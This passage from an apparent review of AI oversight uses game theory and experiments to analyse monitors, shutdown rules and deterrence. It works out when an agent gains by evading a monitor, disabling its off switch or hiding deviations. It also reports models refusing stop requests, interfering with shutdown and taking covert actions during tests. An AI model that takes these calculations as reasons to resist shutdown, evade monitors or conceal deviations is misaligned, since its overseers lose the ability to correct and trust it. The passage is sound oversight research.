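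Another of their tests is closer to the overseer's problem because it checks whether an agent follows a specified policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. After each action, the observer multiplies its wealth by the ratio of the action's probability under a suspected alternative policy to its probability under the specified one. With n agents, the alarm threshold is n/α. A single action that the specified policy never allows makes the wealth infinite, so an overseer with reliable logs needs no statistics to enforce an outright ban. The test is useful for deviations that only change how often an action occurs, such as an agent asking for approval less often than it should.

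Gauthier and colleagues simulated 300 runs of a small two-player game, each lasting 4,000 rounds, in which both players followed the equilibrium. With α set at 20%, 3 of the runs (1%) produced a false alarm. But detection can be slow. In a rock-paper-scissors game with 20 players, 5 of whom chose rock 60% of the time, the test took 2,025 rounds on average. A less strict version, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, took 1,248. Using 50 rounds to pick out the ten most suspicious player-action pairs, and then testing only those, cut this to 802.

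Most of the alarms in that game were for the 15 players who were still choosing evenly. The test checks whether a player could gain by switching moves, and these players could have gained by switching to paper because the others played rock too often. The test correctly detected that the group had left equilibrium, but an overseer that shut down the flagged players would have mostly stopped the wrong ones.

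They also tested compliance with a specified policy in two grid games. In a simplified soccer game, the attacker sometimes followed a timid policy instead of its equilibrium policy. In a predator-prey game, one predator was supposed to move at random but sometimes chased the prey, and the observer did not know how often. In both games, detection time scaled with the inverse square of the deviation's size, so an agent that deviates half as much takes about four times as long to catch. These agents kept deviating at a constant rate, and the researchers leave open how a learning agent would respond to detection.

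*E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to AI agents. A verifier scores the agent's work after each step, and the test compares how likely the scores would be in a failed run and in a successful one. The paper notes that calibrating the scores is not enough to control false alarms. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), estimating the alarm threshold from past runs can make the test more sensitive, but the guarantee on false alarms then holds only with high probability over the sample of past runs.

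### Choosing a monitor

Blackwell dominance is the standard criterion for calling one monitor better than another for every purpose. Monitor P dominates monitor Q if the overseer could reproduce Q's signals by adding noise to P's, without knowing what the agent had done. The overseer could then use P to carry out any policy based on Q. For example, a detailed log dominates a summary of that log.

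*Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) shows that a monitor can look better on many measures without having this property. In its example, an agent may be honest or deviate in one of two ways, A or B, and each monitor gives one of two signals.

| Chance of the first signal | Honest | Deviation A | Deviation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor P | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Monitor Q | 50% | 40% | 73% |

P separates each pair of cases more sharply than Q does, but Liu proves that adding noise to P's signals cannot reproduce Q's, however many tasks the overseer reviews. This disproves a conjecture that a set of such pairwise comparisons is enough to establish dominance in large samples.

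Suppose an overseer must choose whether to continue with an agent or audit it. The agent is equally likely to be honest, to have made deviation A or to have made deviation B. The overseer gets 2 for continuing with an honest agent, 1 for auditing a deviating one and 0 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 0.667 with one signal from P and 0.711 with one signal from Q. P is good at distinguishing A from B, but one signal from it doesn't help this overseer tell whether the agent is honest. The two deviations shift P's signals by the same amount in opposite directions, so either signal leaves the chance that the agent is honest at one-third.

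The overseer can sometimes safely replace one monitor with another. If two monitors check the same quality and differ only in how often they randomly misreport it, the more accurate one can imitate the other by adding noise to its reports. But in another of Liu's examples, a monitor that is better at diagnosing each of two failures still cannot imitate one that is worse at both. Its advantage is slight for one failure and large for the other, so adding enough noise to match the weaker monitor on the second failure would make it too inaccurate on the first.

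Liu also applies monitor Q to a repeated review of an AI agent. The overseer examines a block of n independent tasks and restricts the agent if a particular signal appears at least once. He gives the probability of restriction as 1 − (3/5)^n for deviation A and 1 − (4/15)^n for deviation B. His text refers to the second signal, but these formulas are correct for the first. He then calculates the largest gain from deviating that this rule can deter, given the agent's loss from restriction and the delay before the review.

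That calculation leaves out the honest agent, which the rule restricts with probability 1 − (1/2)^n.

| Tasks in the block (n) | Honest | Deviation A | Deviation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 73% |
| 3 | 88% | 78% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 92% | 99.9% |

The threat of restriction can deter an agent from deviating only if deviating raises its risk of being restricted. Deviation A lowers that risk, so the rule encourages it. Deviation B raises the risk by 23 percentage points when the review covers one task, but by only 3 when it covers five, because the rule then restricts almost every agent, including those that comply. A longer review would help if the overseer responded to the share of suspicious signals across the reviewed tasks instead of to a single signal.

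### Harm that cannot be undone

A deviating agent can keep doing damage while the overseer gathers evidence. After one flag from our original monitor, the overseer could wait for the next result under Continue or under Restrict. If the monitor works equally well under both, the overseer learns the same amount, and Restrict is worth 1.15 more during the wait. As with the earlier one-period trial, this doesn't hold for an agent that behaves well only while restricted.

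If a deviation under Continue could cause the lasting damage of 80 considered earlier, and restriction would prevent it, the overseer should leave Continue once p passes 0.0125. The prior of 0.02 is above that threshold, so every new agent should start out restricted. One period without a flag lowers p to 0.002, and the overseer can then lift the restrictions. If the monitor has flagged an agent once, it takes two periods without a flag before the overseer can lift them.

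If restriction would not prevent the damage, it only sacrifices half of the benefit, so the overseer should choose between Continue and Stop. Stop is better once p passes 0.024, and a single flag puts p at 0.27. Waiting one more period under Restrict would have an expected loss of about 21, so the overseer should stop the agent at once, even though it is probably innocent. The overseer can reduce the loss from stopping an innocent agent by making the stop a pause. If an investigation could determine within one period whether the agent was compliant, the chance to bring back a compliant agent would be worth about 13 at δ = 0.9.

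Permanent shutdown is an irreversible response to uncertain evidence. Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, claims that when beliefs can trigger irreversible acts, more precise information makes collapse more likely, so the players may do better by choosing to know less. His worked example, in which either of two players can cause a default by withdrawing after a bad signal, does not support this. As signals become more precise, the chance that a sound system produces a signal bad enough to trigger withdrawal should fall to zero, but he calculates it as one. Even if the claim holds in other settings, an overseer that can pause an agent has a better option than ignoring evidence.

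OpenAI's monitor reviewed actions only after the agent had taken them, which is too late to prevent irreversible ones. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that faster processing could eventually let the monitor check actions beforehand. Until a monitor can do that, the overseer can require approval for the few irreversible actions and let the agent carry on with its other work.

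## How a shutdown rule changes what the agent does

Requiring approval for irreversible actions protects the overseer only if the agent asks and accepts the answer. Shutdown, which we have assumed until now always works, similarly depends on the agent leaving its off switch alone. Whether the agent does so depends on what it wants, what it knows and how it expects the overseer to decide.

### An agent that shares the overseer's goals

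Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would gain by letting a human overseer switch it off. The agent is considering an action but doesn't know how much the overseer values it. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait. If it waits, the overseer, who knows the action's value, either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The agent wants whatever the overseer wants, so both receive the same payoff.

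Suppose the agent believes the action has a 90% chance of being worth 2 and a 10% chance of being worth −8. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, while waiting for a rational overseer is worth 1.8, because the overseer allows the action only when it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational overseer is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

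The agent benefits from waiting because the overseer's decision carries information. If the overseer switched agents off at random, the agent could always do at least as well by acting immediately or by switching itself off.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the overseer to make any pattern of mistakes. An agent that would otherwise act should wait if the harm prevented by correct shutdowns exceeds the benefit lost to mistaken ones. In our example, if the overseer errs equally often in both directions, the agent should wait if the overseer is wrong less than 31% of the time. If the agent is 99% sure that the action is good, that limit falls to about 4%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

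The same reasoning applies to automatic shutdown rules. Suppose a monitor like the one in the previous section blocks 90% of harmful actions and 5% of good ones. An agent that puts the chance that its action is harmful below about 1.4% would expect to serve the overseer better by evading the monitor. If the agent is overconfident, it will evade the monitor in some of the cases where the overseer most needs it.

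### When the agent knows something the overseer doesn't

In the original game, the overseer knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that an agent sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when it has the same goals as a perfectly rational overseer.

In their example, an overseer wants to delete some files. Only the overseer knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the deletion code it has received is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs for both sides:

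| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the overseer has to decide without knowing which code the agent has. On version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so the overseer switches the agent off. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so the overseer lets the agent run it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1.

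The agent and the overseer do better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. Legacy code then runs on both versions, with a payoff of 3 or −1 depending on the version. Modern code runs only on version 2.0, with a payoff of 5, because the overseer still switches the agent off on version 1.0, which gives a payoff of 0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 1.75.

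An overseer that required approval for every deletion would count the unapproved runs as deviations, but they would not be evidence that the agent had different goals. Banning these runs would lower the expected payoff by 0.75 per request. The overseer could avoid this loss by having the agent report which code it has. The code would then run only where it works, the expected payoff would be 2, and the agent could always wait for approval. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. Partial remedies are less reliable, because allowing limited communication, giving the overseer more information or giving the agent less can each make the agent defer less often.

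An agent may also fail to ask if its overseer routinely approves requests, because it expects approval anyway. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) uses as its main example a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf is about to collapse. Its human supervisor can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. Retrieving an item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, or 49 on average by her estimate, so she would approve. Asking lowers the payoff by 100 and would change nothing, so the robot goes ahead and the shelf is likely to collapse. If the supervisor understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it, and the loss would be 100 instead of 840.

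In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model an agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while an overseer chooses whether to trust it or check. The overseer cannot override an agent that acts without asking, so safety depends on the agent deferring voluntarily. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on both sides' payoffs, an agent that gains by acting more independently cannot make the overseer worse off. They present these conditions as specifications for a designer to meet and do not assume that they hold naturally. Training two language models to play the two roles in simulated tasks involving software tools reduced safety violations.

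### When several agents must defer

An agent that would defer when acting alone may stop deferring when it works alongside other agents. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) describes two agents that each control an advertising campaign under one manager. The manager knows what each campaign is worth but sometimes makes mistakes. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, and their joint value is the average of their individual values, weighted by budget share. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48.

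The two agents have the same goal and disagree only about the facts. If the other campaign is off, each agent prefers to wait, valuing that at 0.49 and launching at 0.48. When both campaigns are available, an agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises is for both to launch without asking. They expect −0.10 and 0.10 from this, although each would expect about 0.4 if both waited.

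Agrawal and colleagues prove that any number of agents will still defer if the value of their joint actions is the sum of the separate values. Small departures from this condition can make an agent stop deferring. With the same uncertainty as in the example, a lone agent waits if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 will wait, but if acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, it will act whenever it expects the other agent to act.

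The model assumes that the agents choose at the same time, can't communicate and have fixed beliefs. Letting them communicate could help or hurt. An overseer can still learn from the model that approving each agent separately is not enough, and that it may be safer to divide work so that the value of one agent's task doesn't depend on another's.

### When the agent has other goals

The agent in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* cares only about its own reward, which we can set at 1 per period. While it cooperates, the overseer shuts it down with probability h between one period and the next. Cooperating is therefore worth 1/(1 − δ(1 − h)). The agent can also confront the overseer, for example by disabling the off switch. This costs it C and the current period's reward, but it then receives 1 in every later period with no risk of shutdown. It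 confronts if

C < δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − h)).

At δ = 0.9 and h = 10%, the right-hand side is 9 − 5.26, so the agent confronts if the cost of confronting is less than about 3.74. At δ = 0.99 and h = 1%, that threshold rises to 48.75. But if δ is 0.9 and h is below about 1.2%, the agent won't confront even at zero cost, because the lost reward outweighs the reduction in risk.

False alarms also matter because they can give a compliant agent a reason to confront the overseer. If the overseer shuts the agent down permanently after any flag from our original monitor, a compliant agent faces a 5% chance of shutdown each period and would accept a loss of up to 2.1 to avoid it. If the overseer requires flags from two independent monitors, the risk falls to 0.25% and the agent has no reason to confront.

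In the model, confrontation always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, the agent at δ = 0.9 and h = 10% would need at least a 58% chance of success for confrontation to be worthwhile, even if the attempt itself took nothing away from its reward. The agent in the model also earns the same reward afterwards, but the agent in the running example would gain more, because once nobody could stop it, it could deviate for a reward of 4 in every period. Deviating from the next period on would be worth 36, compared with 10 for complying under a rule that never stops it by mistake. The threat of shutdown can deter such an agent only if taking control would greatly reduce its reward or is unlikely to succeed.

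If the overseer can predict a confrontation, it should shut the agent down first. An agent that expects this faces a higher h and has even more reason to act early. The paper discusses this feedback informally but keeps h fixed in its calculations. It concludes that peaceful cooperation is stable only if confrontation would leave the agent worse off.

### Agents that accept or seek shutdown

Some designs drop the assumption that shutdown is worth 0 to the agent. Let Z be the value of shutdown to the agent, on a scale where running without interruption is worth 10. At δ = 0.9 and h = 10%, cooperating is worth 5.26 + 0.47Z. If the agent would earn 1 per period after confronting, it won't confront when Z is at least 7.9, even if confronting carries no penalty. Because 7.9 is below 10, this doesn't require the agent to prefer shutdown to running.

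However, shutdown also stops working as a penalty once Z exceeds about 3, because an agent that deviates and is then stopped by the overseer gets 4 + 0.9Z, more than it gets by cooperating. If confrontation doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, no value of Z both deters deviations and removes the reason to confront. Some values do both if confrontation reduces the payoff by at least 2.3.

Another approach is to train agents to be neutral about how long they run. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines a method that rewards agents for choosing each available run length equally often and for performing well within whichever length results. He argues that this neutrality can greatly reduce what an agent achieves. In his example, an agent can collect more coins by extending a two-move game by three moves, but a neutral agent does so only half the time. The loss can be arbitrarily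 large if the extra time is valuable enough.

Thorstad compares such an agent to a taxpayer who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. The taxpayer ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. An agent that reasoned this way about a stop-after-deviation rule would deviate, because deviating yields more for any given length of operation.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent that wants to shut down would be fairly safe but not very useful, since it would switch itself off instead of working. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) suggests making shutdown an agent's primary goal as a failsafe, with useful work as its secondary goal. The agent would run inside two isolated computing environments, one within the other. Any dangerous capability should let it escape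 the weaker inner environment and reach a shutdown button in the outer one. An agent without such capabilities couldn't reach the button and would do the work.

Conitzer acknowledges several problems. The agent might shut itself down in a harmful way, or delay shutdown while it makes major changes to the world to ensure that its plan succeeds. People might respond to each shutdown by making the next one harder, or come to depend on an agent that one day manages to shut itself down. Training could also go wrong in the way that *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes, where an agent rewarded for steps towards shutdown keeps running to collect more of those rewards.

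If an agent seeks shutdown, shutting it down after it breaks the rules would reward it for breaking them. The overseer would have to reverse the policy, and Conitzer mentions promising such an agent shutdown in return for good work.

These designs may be unnecessary for agents that care even moderately about what people want. Thorstad notes that a well-known theorem on shutdown resistance concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. The agent may still comply once asked, just as a dog may prefer to eat something it finds on a walk but drop it when told to. A request to stop is also evidence that continuing may do harm. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, but Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to show that future systems would do so when the result would be catastrophic. His argument does not apply to the agent in the running example, whose payoffs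 give no weight to the overseer's wishes.

### Leaving the agent something to lose

An agent that is certain to be stopped has no reason to comply in the meantime. Marginal deterrence, an idea associated with the economist George Stigler, means setting penalties so that an offender still has something to lose by committing a worse offense.

Suppose the overseer in the running example needs an extra period to carry out a shutdown. An agent that deviated once would deviate again before the shutdown and get a total payoff of 7.6, which is less than the 10 it would get by complying throughout. If shutdown takes two extra periods, the total rises to 10.84, and the rule no longer deters even the first deviation.

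A two-step rule avoids the problem by permanently restricting the agent after its first deviation and shutting it down after its second. At δ = 0.9, as calculated earlier, deviating once and then complying under restriction is worth 8.5 to the agent, less than the 10 from complying throughout. If it deviates again, it gains 1 immediately but loses 4.5 in future payoffs, so the rule deters both deviations. The rule also works if the restriction takes an extra period to impose, because complying in the meantime is worth 5.5 to the agent and deviating again is worth 4.

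The restriction must be severe enough to deter a first deviation but still leave the agent something to lose. If deviating under restriction always gains the agent 1, its payoff from complying under restriction must be between about 0.11 and 0.67 per period. The running example uses 0.5.

The two-step rule works only on more patient agents. It deters the first deviation if

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 0.5δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.857,

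whereas stopping for good after one deviation requires only δ ≥ 0.75. The table compares the two rules with the four-period suspension from earlier. The last two columns give the overseer's total payoff at δ = 0.9.

| Response to a deviation | δ needed to deter the first | Agent that slips 5% of the time | Agent that always deviates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for good | 0.75 | 10.3 | −8 |
| Restrict for good, then stop after another | 0.857 | 12.3 | −8.9 |
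| Suspend for four periods each time | 0.888 | 13.0 | −19.5 |

The two-step rule recovers most of the value that the strict rule loses to accidents, and it loses only 0.9 more than the strict rule when the agent always deviates. It does badly when δ is between 0.75 and 0.857. At δ = 0.8, for example, the agent deviates once and then complies under restriction, so the overseer gets −4 instead of 10 under the strict rule.

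Abreu's result that a single harsh punishment can deter every breach is compatible with marginal deterrence. If the punishment deters every agent, none deviates a first time, so none has to decide whether to deviate again. Marginal deterrence matters because some agents deviate anyway, by accident or because the temptation was greater than the overseer thought.

### Small deviations and concealment

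A mild penalty can work, but the overseer has to weigh it against the agent's gain and the chance of detection. Otherwise it may invite small violations, which is the usual objection to graduated penalties. Suppose a minor deviation gives the agent 1.5 instead of 1, and the overseer responds by restricting it for one period. At δ = 0.9, the agent loses 0.45 from the restriction, so it still gains 0.05 each time and has reason to continue. Under a two-period restriction it loses 0.86, which is enough to deter the deviation. But if the overseer detects only half of these deviations, the expected loss falls to 0.43, and the agent deviates again.

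A harsher penalty can deter with less monitoring. At δ = 0.9 with no false alarms, permanent restriction deters full deviations only if the overseer detects two-thirds of them, while stopping the agent for good requires detecting only one-third. The overseer may therefore be tempted to watch less closely. But *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) finds that severe penalties deter only if the overseer is committed to gathering information.

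Harsher penalties also give the agent more reason to hide what it has done. An agent that has slipped by accident loses 9 if it is shut down and 4.5 if it is permanently restricted, and would sacrifice up to that amount to avoid detection. An agent that deviates on purpose gains 3, so if it could hide the deviation for certain by sacrificing less than 3, no penalty would deter it.

A change to speeding penalties in Queensland, Australia, shows both effects in people. In *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026) studied a July 2022 reform that raised fines for all speeding offences. For driving 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, it also raised the penalty from one demerit point to three. Drivers who collect 12 points within three years can lose their licence. Reoffending among drivers caught at 11 or 12 km/h over the limit fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 13%. They found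 no comparable fall where only the fines rose.

But car owners also became more likely to name someone else as the driver when they faced the extra points. This happened with mobile cameras, which may photograph a car from behind, but not with fixed cameras, which photograph the driver from the front. Fines and points rose together in the group that reoffended less, so the study cannot fully separate their effects. Still, the difference between the cameras suggests that escalating penalties work better when offenders cannot dispute who was responsible. For an AI agent, this would mean keeping logs that it cannot edit and that show which actions were its own.

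The overseer can also encourage honesty by responding less severely to deviations that the agent reports. Reported deviations still need some penalty, or the agent could deviate, report it and carry on. Restricting the agent for 11 periods lowers its payoff by about 3.09, slightly more than the 3 it gained by deviating. If the overseer permanently stops agents that it catches hiding a deviation, the agent does better by reporting whenever its chance of being caught exceeds about 34%. This assumes that the agent knows it has deviated, but an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may not.

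## Experiments with people and with AI models

The rules compared so far work only if agents respond to them as the theory predicts, and people often depart from such predictions. In the centipede experiments that Seven mentions, people sometimes cooperate although backward induction implies they should stop at once. The other player gains from this unexpected cooperation, whereas an overseer loses when an agent deviates. Experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma are closer to the overseer's problem, because players have to respond to harmful moves that may have been accidental.

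### How people respond to possible accidents

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 volunteers at Harvard play a repeated game in pairs. In each round, a player could cooperate, which lost the player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points depending on the session, or defect, which changed neither score. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In most sessions, the computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8. Players saw what their partner did but not what the partner had meant to do. Similarly, an overseer with a complete log but no explanation for an entry can see what an AI agent did but not what it meant to do.

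When cooperation gave the partner only 3 points, players cooperated 32% of the time. With larger benefits, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time, and most were slow to punish. After a partner's first defection, players who had been cooperating kept cooperating in 63% to 67% of cases. Once they had started punishing, they went back to cooperating in 18% to 33% of the rounds where they could. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that only 4% to 11% of players in these sessions punished immediately and permanently.

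The possibility of accidents made people more lenient. When the benefit was 8, players overlooked a first defection 42% of the time if there were no errors, 77% if the computer reversed one move in 16, and 66% if it reversed one in eight. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error.

The researchers simulated how much each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies that people used. With benefits of 4 or more, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies did not punish a first defection, and many also returned to cooperation after punishing. With a benefit of 3, always defecting was the most common strategy and earned the most. FORRT's replication catalogue entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one replication of the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and counts it as successful.

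Whether an overseer should be equally lenient depends on how much it loses from a mistake, compared with what it gains from cooperation. With a benefit of 8, two cooperating players get 6 each, and a player who cooperates with a defector loses 2, a third as much. With a benefit of 3, the loss is still 2, but two cooperating players get only 1 each, and leniency wasn't worthwhile. Under Continue in the running example, the overseer loses 8 from a deviation and gains 2 from compliance, a worse ratio than in any of the sessions. Under Restrict, it loses 1 or gains 1, the same ratio as in the sessions with a benefit of 4. The experiment therefore gives some support to keeping an agent on restricted terms after one deviation, but little to continuing as before.

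A lenient rule can also give an agent a reason to space out its deviations. Players using one popular strategy in the experiment punished only after two defections in a row. In the simulations, a player facing this strategy did better by alternating between defecting and cooperating than by using the same strategy. In the running example, if the overseer ignored isolated deviations, an agent that deviated every other period would get 25.8 instead of 10 at δ = 0.9, and the overseer would get −32.6.

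Fudenberg and colleagues found that a harsher version, which punishes permanently after two bad rounds in a row, can be an equilibrium when the benefit is 8. A player could safely defect once if accidents never happened. Because they do happen, a player who has just defected may trigger the punishment by mistake in the next round, and this risk is enough to deter defection. But defecting on a cooperating partner yields only 2 more in that game (8 instead of 6), while the agent in the running example gets 3 more by deviating (4 instead of 1). If the overseer stopped the agent after two deviations in a row, and the agent slipped 10% of the time, a deliberate deviation would lower its later payoffs by only 0.9, less than the 3 it would gain immediately.

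Forgiveness also does well in computer models where players make mistakes. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) simulates populations in which successful strategies spread. Wherever cooperation takes hold, a strategy that soon returns to cooperation makes up more than half of the population. Forgiveness fails if cooperation is worth too little or if exploiters already dominate. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compares limited retaliation with permanent punishment in games where players can revise their actions until a deadline. Forgiveness again helps when players make errors, as long as they can still punish a mistake properly. This matches the running example, where suspension suited agents that slip but not agents that always deviate.

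### Language models in repeated games

A threat of later punishment can influence an AI model only if the model takes the future into account. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026), Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, played five repeated games against itself. Under one procedure, the model predicted its opponent's next move and responded to that move alone. Under another, it inferred the opponent's strategy and compared plans for the rest of the game.

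Kang predicted that the first procedure would often reach an equilibrium of the one-round game but generally fail to sustain cooperation that depends on later rewards, while the second would succeed. The simulations confirmed this. The same model might therefore follow a stop-after-deviation rule only when its software makes it plan ahead. However, neither player in these games could restrict the other or end the game. Kang also cites earlier experiments in which small changes in wording altered how language models played.

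### Whether models stop when told to

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models comply with a request to stop. They inserted a stop request partway through recordings of agents at work and noted how each model responded. The recordings came from 50 tasks or sessions in each of SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). They tested seven models with six versions of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

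A model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all counted as non-compliance. The overall non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests in which models could not check who had sent the request. In another test, they planted stop requests in files and query results that the agent read. An agent should ignore these, since otherwise anyone who can edit a file could shut it down.

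| Model | Non-compliance, SWE-chat | Non-compliance, Terminal-Bench | Non-compliance, Terminal-Bench without signature check | Planted requests that stopped the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
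| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature check, models that usually obeyed real requests also tended to obey planted ones. Fable 5 and Qwen ignored almost all the planted requests, but also many real ones. The check removed most of this trade-off for Fable 5, which then obeyed every real request on Terminal-Bench. Low compliance without a check may therefore be due more to reasonable suspicion than to unwillingness to stop.

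Suspicion of the request doesn't explain every failure to stop. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was valid. On Terminal-Bench the figure was 11%, and the most common stated reason for not stopping was that the request looked suspicious. Most of those cases came from Qwen, which seldom used the check. In other responses, the model put the task first or argued that it was nearly finished. A separate AI model sorted the responses by stated reason, which may not be the real cause.

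The wording of the stop request also affected compliance. Without the signature check, agents failed to comply most often when told that they had used 95% of their token budget (their allowance of text to process) and must stop, with non-compliance of 21% on SWE-bench and 31% on Terminal-Bench. Kimi took one such message as a reason to finish quickly. When agents were told that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, non-compliance was only 1% and 3%.

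With the check available, rates in all three collections were lowest after a message saying that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. This message may have worked because it removed the reason to finish. On SWE-chat, a plain request to stop had the highest rate, at 2.7% overall and 18.2% for Qwen. An overseer can't assume that a request that works for one model or task will work for another.

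In the tests without a signature check, most non-compliant agents kept working. Only 23% openly postponed or refused, so an overseer that looks only for refusals would miss the rest.

These rates can change the overseer's choice in the running example, where Stop has so far always worked. Suppose the overseer can only ask the agent to stop, and an agent that ignores the request works without restrictions for the coming period. If the agent ignores a share e of requests, Stop is worth e × (2 − 10p). For an agent that is certain to deviate, this equals −8e, which is worse than the −1 from Restrict once e exceeds 12.5%. At Qwen's 11.7%, the overseer should choose Restrict over Stop until p reaches 0.92, instead of 0.5. Maximin would also select Restrict, because the worst outcome of Stop would be −8. This assumes the overseer can enforce restrictions without the agent's cooperation. An overseer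 that can cut off the agent's access from outside doesn't need to rely on a request.

The tests measured only one response to each request, and the researchers blocked any task commands that agents issued on the two benchmarks. A model might also have behaved better because it recognised a test. External AI judges rated how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79 on average, about the same as real deployment transcripts at 0.81, while SWE-bench scored 0.95 and Terminal-Bench 0.98. However, the tested models may have noticed signs of a test that the judges did not.

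An agent could also pass these tests while trying to prevent anyone from sending a stop request. Biyani and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the incentive to avoid shutdown with the training method that Thorstad criticised, which makes agents neutral about how long they run. Their paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports that in unfamiliar settings the trained agents were significantly less likely to give something up to influence when they would be shut down. This is evidence that training can weaken the incentive, but it doesn't resolve Thorstad's objection that neutral agents may achieve much less.

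### Training models to stop breaking rules covertly

Retraining could change a deviating agent's conduct while preserving its abilities. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment run with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written rules before acting. The rules prohibit covert actions and tell the model to report any violations.

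Training reduced covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The tests covered more than 180 environments that other researchers had built independently of the training tasks, so the models had not just memorised the right answers. Rare but serious failures remained. In conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, where a model might claim to have completed a task that it hadn't, training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%. This was a smaller improvement, but OpenAI measured the two kinds of behaviour differently, so the reductions are not directly comparable.

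Part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. The trained models reasoned more often about being evaluated. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such reasoning from a model's written thoughts, and rarer when they added it. Ordinary training to improve models' abilities also made them more aware of tests. OpenAI acknowledges that training might remove the tendency to deceive or teach a model to hide it better, and that the two can look the same from outside. The researchers could investigate the difference only because they could read the models' reasoning.

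Clean results on recognisable tests are poor evidence that retraining has worked. Suppose the overseer thinks retraining is equally likely to have removed the problem or to have taught the agent to deviate only when it doesn't recognise a test. If the agent recognises every test, clean results leave the chance that it is hiding the problem at 50%. If it recognises 90% of tests, independently of one another, ten clean results reduce that chance to 26%, and thirty reduce it to 4%. If it recognises 99%, thirty clean results still leave the chance at 43%. Making tests harder to recognise can therefore provide more evidence than running more of them.

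OpenAI's experiment predates GPT-5. In it, OpenAI trained models that had shown covert behaviour in tests, not agents that had caused an incident in real use. The experiment did not compare retraining with restriction, so it does not show which would have prevented more harm.

### Sanctions that were never triggered

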